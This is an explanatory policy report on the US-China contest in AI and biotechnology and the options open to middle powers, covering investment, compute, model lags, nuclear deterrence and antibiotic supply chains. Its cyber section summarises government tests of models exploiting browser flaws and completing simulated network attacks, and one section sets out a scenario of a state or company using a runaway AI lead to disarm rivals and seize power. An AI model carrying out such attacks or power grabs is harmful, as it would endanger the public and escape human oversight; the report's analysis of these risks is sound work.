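# The rivalry between the United States and China over AI and biotechnology, and the choices open to the UK, the EU and other middle powers

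## The two technologies, the two rivals and the states between them

The United States and China are competing to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and in biotechnology, the design and engineering of living systems to make medicines, crops, materials and other products. Companies in these two countries build the most capable AI models, and other governments depend on what those companies sell and on what Washington and Beijing allow them to sell. This dependence is a particular problem for the middle powers, which are states or blocs with real economic and diplomatic influence that cannot match either rival. They include the United Kingdom, the European Union and its members, Japan, South Korea and Canada.

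### Frontier AI and its supply chain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the model, which means running it on huge quantities of text, images and other data and adjusting the parameters little by little to improve its output. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment. Some laws define the frontier with a numerical threshold. California, for example, counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A fixed threshold goes out of date as computers improve, so most people use the word "frontier" more loosely.

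How a developer releases a model matters to foreign governments because it determines whether the developer can later withdraw access. Most leading American companies keep a model's trained parameters on their own machines and let customers use it over the internet, so they can cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them, and the developer cannot take them back. Chinese companies offer open-weight models close to the frontier at very low cost, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

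Training and running models takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Compute depends on a long AI supply chain. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) traces this chain from raw materials, components and energy, through semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, models and communications networks, to the devices and applications people use. This wide definition includes makers of gas turbines and telecoms equipment, and so some of Europe's larger technology firms, such as Ericsson and Nokia.

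Different countries lead in different layers. China has the advantage in electricity, where its enormous building programme could help it narrow the AI gap (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply much of what the factories need: lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon with light), optics, wafers and the fast memory that sits beside the processor. American companies dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out time in data centres.

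A hospital in Lyon might therefore run a French application on an American model, in a rented data centre full of chips that a Taiwanese factory made with Dutch machines. Some links in that chain are easy to swap, but others are bottlenecks, which one or a few suppliers control and nobody can soon replace. A government with legal authority over a bottleneck can use export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, software or services to foreign countries or persons. American controls apply well beyond the US, and Brookings points out that they cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with US technology. They can also apply to finished models. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to suspend two of its models.

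### Biotechnology, and why governments care about both

Biotechnology covers bacteria that make human insulin, crops that resist pests, vaccines, gene therapies for inherited disease and enzymes for washing powder. Most of the modern field relies on reading DNA, writing new DNA to order and editing the DNA inside living cells. AI helps with some work in the field, for example by predicting the shapes of proteins and proposing new proteins.

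The covid-19 pandemic showed governments why they might want these abilities at home. Countries that made vaccines, or had paid for them early, generally got them first, and some producers restricted exports while other countries waited. Ordinary medicines also have long supply chains. China has for years supplied ingredients for other countries' drugs, and it now develops many new drugs of its own. Biotechnology is also dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and military or harmful ends. For example, some of the knowledge that helps a laboratory make a vaccine could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

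AI is dual-use in the same sense. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the US military used Anthropic's Claude model in its operations in Iran, and China has a policy of moving civilian technologies, including AI, quickly into its armed forces. Schwab and colleagues say the risks of the newest general-purpose models include meaningful help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. There is also an economic motive. Brookings describes AI as becoming part of the basic infrastructure of power, with consequences for industry, defence, science and health. If a country rebuilds its hospitals and factories around a foreign model and then loses access, it will find the model harder to replace than a consumer gadget.

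### How far ahead the two rivals are

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion into those in China, according to Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The United States received more than four-fifths of the world total.

| | Private AI investment, 2025 ($bn) | Private AI investment, 2013–2025 ($bn) | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 |
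|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 757.3 | 1,953 |
| China | 12.4 | 131.8 | 161 |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 34.1 | 172 |
| France | 4.4 | 15.6 | 84 |
| Canada | 4.3 | 19.6 | 79 |
| Germany | 3.9 | 17.2 | 92 |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 10.8 | 59 |
| Japan | 1.1 | 7.0 | 56 |

Europe as a whole drew $20.9 billion in 2025. That total appears to include the UK, which would leave about $15 billion for the EU and its smaller neighbours, roughly a twentieth of the American figure.

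These numbers understate China's effort because they leave out state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which pursue both profit and state policy goals, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Adding all of it to China's private total since 2013 cuts the American lead from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. This comparison is rough because the periods don't quite match, but it suggests that the 23-to-1 ratio for 2025 is a poor guide to the two countries' overall effort.

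The table also leaves out what the largest companies spend on their own buildings and machines. Brookings expected capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. At the end of October, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the total at as much as $828 billion, based on company plans and with Elon Musk's SpaceX in place of Oracle. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion across three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. It is unclear whether the American companies can sustain their spending. Four of the five in the October count spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and investors have begun to worry.

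European public programmes are small by comparison. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres). The EU and its member governments would provide up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The combined €30 billion (around $35 billion) is about 4 per cent of what the five American companies may spend in 2026. The British government leads Europe in public AI contracts, but Stanford HAI puts its total for 2013 to 2024 at $1.6 billion, of which $454 million came in 2024.

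Money matters here mostly because it buys compute, which researchers can estimate more directly. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the buildings could handle, and combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit of comparison, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. Two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it, so the choice of site does not explain the gap.

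According to Epoch AI, the research group where Cottier and Bye work, the world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, roughly as many as Horinger has now. The record has since doubled every seven months.

Comparing the biggest sites exaggerates the overall gap between the two countries. Segal writes that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent. Everyone else, including the UK, the entire EU, Japan and the Gulf states, shared the remaining tenth. The American lead is larger when measured by who designed the chips instead of where they are located. At the end of 2025, chips designed by US firms provided 96 per cent of capacity, and Nvidia's alone provided 67 per cent, according to figures from the Stanford survey cited in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. *How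 far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

China's models are surprisingly close to America's, given how much less hardware it has. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. South Korea's science ministry, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, counted 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Middle powers could take some encouragement from China's evident ability to stay fairly close with much less hardware, but China still has far more compute, and far more money in AI, than any of them.

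### What counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some define it by military and material strength, others by regional influence, behaviour in international institutions, or how a government describes itself. Writers on AI tend to use the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China.

Schwab and colleagues object that wealth is the wrong test because it leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers in the study's sample. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation still affects how companies deploy their models. France and Canada qualify because their best-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, fall below the Californian threshold on estimated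 training compute. The UK is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and builds frontier models but belongs to an American company.

The disagreement is partly about what such states can hope to do. A list of rich economies highlights what they could build if they pooled their money, while a list of places without a frontier developer highlights their shared weakness of having to govern models that foreign companies make.

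Schwab and colleagues count the EU as a middle power, as does Segal, although it is not a state. There are good reasons to count it. The EU writes binding AI law for all its members, above all the AI Act of 2024, and companies that want to sell in its market have to deal with it as one body. It also signs some agreements as a bloc, and in June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on secure AI supply chains. But France at first opposed joining, and Brookings describes member states competing over where to put data centres and whose national champion should lead. The EU often behaves like 27 middle powers on questions of money and industry, so it makes sense to look at the members as well as the bloc.

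Much of the term's current popularity comes from *Davos 2026*, the speech Carney (2026) gave as Canada's prime minister to the World Economic Forum on 20 January. He declared "a rupture, not a transition" in the world order. Canada had reason to worry, since Donald Trump had repeatedly talked of making it the 51st American state, as the German broadcaster DW noted. Carney argued that great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. In his view, a middle power that bargains alone with a great power is in a weak position and ends up competing with its peers to be the most accommodating, while one that tries to supply all its own needs becomes poorer. Warning that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu", he proposed that middle powers share the cost of independence by forming different coalitions for different problems.

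Carney devoted a single sentence to AI. He said, without naming any project, that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not be forced to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyper-scalers are the giant cloud companies).

*The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (Internationale Politik, 2026) called Carney's Davos speech by far the best statement yet from a Western head of government on how middle powers can handle the current situation, but asked for more realism and honesty. Wooldridge (2026), in *Carney's Davos Speech Has a Big Hole in It*, was much less impressed. Carney warned in the speech against dealing with a hegemon one-to-one, yet he also announced a new strategic partnership between Canada and China. This shows one difficulty with his approach, which is that middle powers have their own interests and each will need to get more from a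 coalition than from a separate deal.

Middle powers have several options in AI and biotechnology. They can bargain for dependable access by offering things the two rivals need, such as chipmaking machines or minerals. They can build capacity at home or with partners, often in the name of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can develop, run or control without another state's permission. They can adopt the technology quickly and let others pay to develop the most advanced systems. This is easiest when the frontier premium, the margin by which the best AI systems beat open or cheap alternatives, is small. Or they can seek limits on what developers do, through regulation, international agreements and the kind of testing done by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced models.

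## How a lead in AI could become power over other states

A lead in AI means having better models than anyone else, or more computing power to run them on. Power over another state means being able to change what its government does. An AI lead doesn't give a state that power by itself, so anyone who claims that it brings power has to explain how. The usual explanations are faster economic growth, faster research, cyber operations, military planning and weapons, and control over a service that other countries need. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

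### Faster economic growth

If AI can do a large share of office work, and later physical work through robots, a country's effective workforce could grow much faster than its population, because companies can copy the software onto as many machines as they can afford. Output would rise, and tax revenue and the military budget could rise with it.

If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 10 per cent a year while the other grows at 2 per cent, the first will be about 2.13 times the size of the second after ten years (1.10¹⁰ ≈ 2.59 against 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). Even if the first had started at half the size of the second, it would end the decade slightly larger. If both governments spend the same share of output on their armed forces, the faster-growing country's military budget also more than doubles relative to the other's.

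For a lead in AI to become power over other states through economic growth, AI has to raise growth enormously and keep it that high for a decade. The gains also have to stay mostly in the leading country, which is hard to achieve when AI companies want foreign customers. A French insurer that uses an American model sends some money to the United States but keeps much of the benefit, which is one reason some people think adopting AI matters more than inventing it.

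China's economic growth averaged nearly 10 per cent a year for about three decades from around 1980. This gradually made China far more powerful, but it still cannot dictate to the United States or Japan. AI has not produced growth like that in any rich country. Its clearest economic effect so far comes from the investment it attracts. The hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres add to American output while construction lasts, whether or not anyone uses the finished centres profitably.

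Growth also needs things that software cannot supply. Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, discussed these limits in an October 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which the Chinese site Huxiu summarised in *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). They describe the two rivals' strengths and weaknesses as nearly opposite: China is strong in manufacturing but short of advanced chips, while the United States has too few minerals and an ageing electricity grid. Both must also pay for the race. In 2024 the US government spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than on defence. They think a great power can manage two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare, but will struggle with all three.

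### Faster research

AI could also help a country invent things sooner, including better weapons, materials and medicines. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed PhD-level experts in chemistry and biology at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed.

Most research includes some waiting, however. A ten-month project might involve six months of reading, coding and analysis and four months of physical experiments. If AI did the first part ten times as fast, the project would take 4.6 months, about 2.2 times as fast overall. Even an infinitely fast AI could only cut it to four months, a speed-up of 2.5 times. The biggest gains should therefore come in fields that need few physical experiments, such as AI research itself.

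Better AI could help build still better AI. METR, an American non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, studied this at Anthropic with access to the company's internal information. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Help from AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

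Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the testers found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, the company has found useful methods that its competitors lack.

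Faster AI research will not necessarily keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the process into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour has to produce more useful research overall, and that research has to produce better models. If the links are strong enough, each improvement takes less time than the last. If the first took six months and each later one took 20 per cent less time than the one before, an unlimited number of improvements would in theory fit into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 30 months. If each later one instead took 20 per cent longer, the fifth alone would take more than a year.

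Davidson thinks METR's findings make full automation of AI research look much closer but are weaker evidence for this kind of runaway acceleration. Researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments on chips, so a shortage of chips could limit the acceleration. A doubling of speed without this bottleneck is evidence against the view that the shortage would stop the acceleration at once, but the bottleneck could still appear later.

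AI is also worse at some parts of research than at others. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model thoroughly on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for whether a research direction is promising.

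Even a large research lead gives a state power only if it can use the results before other states learn them. A published discovery helps everyone with the skill and equipment to apply it. AI companies now keep many of their methods secret, so a state can more easily use results first in AI than in most of science.

### Cyber operations

A model that is good at hacking can search software for flaws, write code to exploit them, and move through a network until it reaches something valuable. The state that controls the model can then steal secrets or disable machines. A state with a large lead could do this to many targets at once without many more skilled hackers.

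There is direct evidence that models can do several of these steps. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests, one of which had the models try to exploit 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. The most serious outcome was being able to run any code. The most capable American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

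The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average. One of them finished the whole attack in six out of ten attempts, and another in seven. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results are good evidence that these models can attack small, badly protected organisations, but it is much less certain how they would fare against a well-defended ministry.

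A state can turn hacking skill into lasting power only if its targets stay vulnerable. Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find and repair flaws, so it matters who gets a new model first. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it would give governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. A government that can decide which allies get such a model early has some influence over them, even if it never attacks anyone.

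Hacking is better suited to spying than to coercion. A government that threatens to shut down another country's hospitals has to make the threat believable, but if it proves it has access, the defenders learn where to look. It may gain more by secretly reading ministers' email during a trade negotiation.

### Military planning and weapons

Armed forces can use AI to sort through satellite images and intercepted messages, choose targets, plan supplies and steer drones when an enemy jams their radio links. If a commander can make good decisions in minutes and the opponent needs hours, the opponent will keep responding to a situation that has already changed. AI could also help engineers design better missiles, sensors and defences.

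A better AI model helps an army only if soldiers trust it, it works even when the enemy feeds it false information, and the army has enough weapons to carry out its plans. China's strength in manufacturing could partly offset an American lead in models, because drones and missiles still have to be made in factories.

The public evidence is thin. Even for the best-documented case, the American use of Claude in operations in Iran, nobody has published a measurement of how much it helped. The case showed that a government may have trouble controlling the technology it relies on. Segal says that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk while its forces were still using Claude. AI companies also have much more money for AI than civilian agencies do. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence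 AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024.

Whether a leading state uses AI mainly for military or economic purposes affects how widely it will share its models. As AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains, a state can keep military AI largely to itself and still benefit from it. A state that wants economic growth from AI has to spread it through its own economy, and ideally its allies' economies, which makes secrets harder to keep. A middle power is therefore more likely to get good access if AI's main value turns out to be economic.

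### Control over a service others need

The most ordinary way for a state to gain power from AI is through sales to other countries. Once foreign hospitals, banks and ministries depend on a supplier's models, the supplier's government can threaten to cut them off. It may not have to make the threat, because customers that fear losing access will avoid offending it.

A government can use its companies' AI services to put pressure on another state only if the customer lacks a good substitute, and the government has the legal power to stop the service and is willing to accept the losses. American companies would lose income from a cut-off, and foreign buyers would then have a strong reason to look elsewhere.

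In June 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's offer to the 15 partner countries, the US government ordered the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government soon lifted the restriction. The order showed that Washington could interrupt the service, even for allies, but not that a cut-off can force a government to change its policy.

Companies could use the same dependence for their own ends. Segal warns that they could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models during a dispute over tax or content moderation. A finance minister planning a digital services tax might have to consider that risk even if relations with Washington were excellent.

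### How far behind the followers are

All of these possibilities depend on the size of the lead, which researchers usually measure in time. They take a trailing model's current score and check how long ago the leader first reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general comparison, using an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

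These figures depend on when they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

Other testers find larger gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's counterpart to AISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In CAISI's statistical method, a model's chance of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and CAISI estimated both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The tests DeepSeek chose itself implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because it committed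 to its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, although it works for a government with a stake in the result.

The same evaluation helps to translate a lead in months into a difference in performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale and DeepSeek scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task. Where DeepSeek has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. But the gap varies widely between subjects. GPT-5.5 led by 100 per cent to 97 on one mathematics contest, and by 78 per cent to 44 on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another.

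| Latest measurements | Model | Time behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| General ability, April 2026 (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | about 8 months |

The followers are generally further behind in cyber work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, found a similar delay for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that Moonshot's newest model had matched a Claude model from June on three simulated networks. AISI thinks the gap has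 stayed broadly the same while the models that anyone can download have become more capable.

A Chinese model can look close to the leading American models or far behind them, depending on the test. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*. Raschka puts the model 95 days behind at release, and it was far behind on the British and American hacking tests.

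The value of a lead of a few months depends on how fast the best models are improving. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. If a follower is *L* months behind and the time horizon doubles every *D* months, the leader's time horizon is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as the follower's. With a 3.6-month doubling time, a four-month lead gives a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2. If the time horizon doubled only once a year, the same lead would give a factor of 2^(4/12), or about 1.3.

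| Lag | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 8 months | 4.7 times | 1.6 times |

The doubling time for AI models' time horizons is uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) put it at about 196 days over the whole period it had measured and 131 days since 2023. At those rates, a four-month lead would mean a time horizon about 1.5 or 1.9 times as long. Estimates for individual models also have wide margins of error. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under two hours to over 20.

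A 2.2-fold lead on this measure does not give the leader 2.2 times as much power. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, so a follower four months behind would be at about 12. The difference may hardly matter for a job that would take a person three hours, but on a 20-hour job the leader's model will usually succeed and the follower's usually won't, until the follower catches up a few months later. The measure also leaves out how many copies of a model each side can run. Even with an equally good model, China could run far fewer copies because it is short of chips.

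### The claim of decisive strategic advantage

Some people expect AI to produce far more than an edge in trade or intelligence. They expect it to produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The argument builds on the feedback loop in AI research. Suppose one developer automates its research and the doubling time falls from 3.6 months to one month. A follower that stays four months behind would then trail by a factor of 2⁴, or 16, up from 2.2, even if it made no mistakes. In this scenario, the leading state uses its superior AI to break into its rivals' networks, design new weapons and eventually disarm those rivals. It then stops anyone else from building a competing system. In Segal's version of the self-improvement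 scenario, the middle powers never catch up. He also raises the possibility that a company, rather than a state, would hold the advantage and use it to seize power.

A serious objection to this argument is that rivals can copy the leader's models. A trained model is a set of files, which a spy could steal. A rival can also use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Followers have stayed within months of the frontier for years, a pattern that oiip, the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, calls the great equaliser, at least for now. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* goes further and argues that the lead on standard tests changes hands monthly and gives nobody a durable advantage.

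But the leader could still pull away from its rivals. Distillation passes on only the abilities that a rival can observe, and American companies block many dangerous cyber requests in the public versions of their models. Kimi K3's poor hacking results would fit this pattern, and The Decoder has suggested distillation as a possible explanation for them. Stealing a model's files gives a rival that model, but not the research team, automated laboratory or chips that will produce the next one. And if the leader keeps its best models for its own use, rivals cannot distil them and may not know how far behind they are.

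Physical limits slow nearly every step after the research. A new design for a missile interceptor is of little use until a factory has made a few thousand interceptors. Power stations, chip factories and shipyards take years to build, and rivals with satellites would see much of the construction. If those rivals remain only months behind in AI while the leader needs years to build the weapons, they have time to respond. A sudden advantage is more plausible in cyber operations, the main exception, because they need very little construction.

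Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that a lead in AI could give a state power over its rivals. A state can deter even a much stronger enemy if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack and could be fired back. This is why nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines and move them around on trucks. Unless AI can defeat those forces, a state that leads in AI cannot safely impose its will on China, Russia or France, even with a far larger economy and better conventional weapons.

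AI might weaken a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack in several ways. It could combine faint signals from many sensors to find submarines, or track mobile launchers in satellite images. It could also help to disable the communications leaders use to order a launch, or guide interceptors towards the missiles that survive. OpenAI, in a February 2026 paper on international security, lists capability thresholds that "flip deterrence dynamics" among the features of AI that most deserve study. It also points out that the nuclear era included harrowing close calls and a great deal of luck, so the existing balance was never perfectly safe.

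An attacker would need almost complete success. Suppose it faces 50 mobile launchers and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives and can destroy a city. If the chance per launcher is 95 per cent, the chance of destroying all 50 falls to about 8 per cent. The attacker would also have to trust an AI system's estimate of those odds without having tried the attack.

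Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks light and radio waves after a short distance, so navies mostly listen for sound, but modern submarines are very quiet. Better software can pick a faint signal out of noise, but only if there is a signal and enough sensors in the ocean to detect it. As of 2026, there is no public evidence that any state can track all of another state's missile submarines.

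The calculation with 50 launchers assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. An attack on communications is more worrying because it could disable many weapons at once. Governments have some protection against this. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so the captain doesn't need a working link to London.

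Britain aims to keep at least one missile submarine at sea at all times, and when only one is at sea, its deterrent depends on that submarine staying hidden. Because Britain and France have small nuclear forces, AI that made submarines even somewhat easier to find would threaten their deterrents well before it threatened that of the United States. Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada have no nuclear weapons and rely on American protection, so they would become more dependent on Washington if American AI weakened the Chinese or Russian arsenals. A rival that expected to lose its deterrent might threaten to attack data centres before that happened.

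On present evidence, a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed great power looks unlikely without several large breakthroughs in both AI and hardware. This is much less reassuring for a middle power, which can lose a trade dispute or its best companies to a rival that has nothing close to a decisive advantage.

### Four scenarios for middle powers

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sets out four scenarios. Each combines fast or slow progress at the frontier with a large or small frontier premium.

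Chokepoint World is the scenario in which progress is fast and the premium is large. Huge amounts of compute produce dramatic gains, companies learn to prevent distillation and protect their methods, and export controls help the United States keep its lead in chips, so the gap between American and Chinese systems grows. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict its best models, and even allies may get access only for some government agencies. The main winners are the United States and the middle powers that control an indispensable part of the supply chain.

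The entries for the other three scenarios in this table are inferences from the two variables and the names.

| Scenario | Progress | Premium | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The leader, and states with a bottleneck to bargain with | States that need the best models and have nothing to offer for them |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | States that can reorganise firms and public services quickly | Slow adopters, even rich ones |
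| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The leader and the allies it trusts most | States in the lower tiers |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Most middle powers, especially those with skilled workers and competitive firms | Countries that spent heavily on copying the frontier |

In Transform or Die, nearly everyone can get very capable AI, so the leader has little to withhold. The danger comes from competitors who use the same models better and from hostile groups who can also download them. Tiered Access gives the leader more control, but progress is slow enough that an excluded country has time to build or buy an alternative. Adopt for Advantage is the mildest of the four, because a country can wait for others to pay for the research, choose a cheap model and concentrate on using it well.

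Winter-Levy and colleagues admit that the two variables are connected. If progress comes mainly from using more compute, it may be fast and favour whoever has the most chips, which makes Chokepoint World more likely than it would be if the variables were independent. The world could also move from one scenario to another. They think a position at a supply-chain bottleneck is useful in almost every case, and most useful in the scenarios most dangerous for middle powers.

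The premium also varies between users. In late 2026 progress is fast, and the best open-weight model is about three months behind on general tasks. For a hospital that wants to summarise letters, the premium may already be close to zero, and its situation resembles Transform or Die. A bank that must defend itself against attackers with a better model is closer to Chokepoint World.

Experts disagree sharply about how many actors will be able to build frontier AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, reports a survey of more than 350 people in foreign policy and related fields. Of these, 46 per cent expected that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier models by 2035, while 54 per cent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Only a tenth chose a position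 near the middle. More than 60 per cent thought that a government takeover of a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate the technology, and more than 65 per cent thought that a major open release would spread it.

Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which approaches the problem from the American side, considers a factor missing from Carnegie's matrix, namely whether China is really racing for the frontier or putting its resources elsewhere. The answer matters to middle powers because Chinese companies supply the best open-weight models. If those companies stopped releasing them, or Beijing told them to stop, the best alternative on Raschka's figures would be Amazon Ergo, and the three-month gap would grow to almost six months.

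## How a lead in biotechnology could become power over other states

A lead in biotechnology is harder to define than a lead in AI, because a country can dominate antibiotics and still buy its best seeds and cancer drugs abroad. A country could gain power over other states if they relied on its medicines, ingredients or factories. It could also gain power by holding biological data that nobody else has, earning a large income from new medicines, or writing the rules that drug companies follow. Better crops and materials would make it harder for other states to put pressure on it, and its armed forces might benefit too. Dependence on medicines is the best documented of these routes.

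### From a fermentation tank to a hospital pharmacy

Amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, is the most prescribed antibiotic in the United States. Production starts in a large tank, where a mould makes penicillin G. An enzyme cuts this down to a smaller molecule called 6-APA. Chemists attach a new side group to make amoxicillin powder, the active ingredient. Another factory turns the powder into capsules or syrup, which a wholesaler delivers to hospitals and pharmacies.

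The bottleneck in amoxicillin production is 6-APA, the molecule from which the drug is made. Rechenberg and Triglavcanin (2026), in *Foreign control of antibiotic supply*, count only seven sites worldwide that make it. Five are in China, which has about 90 per cent of the capacity. India produces much of the world's finished amoxicillin but buys more than 90 per cent of its 6-APA from China, so a European hospital that buys Indian capsules still depends on Chinese factories. Switching to a related drug may not help, because Cashman testified to a US congressional committee that five other penicillins start from the same molecule.

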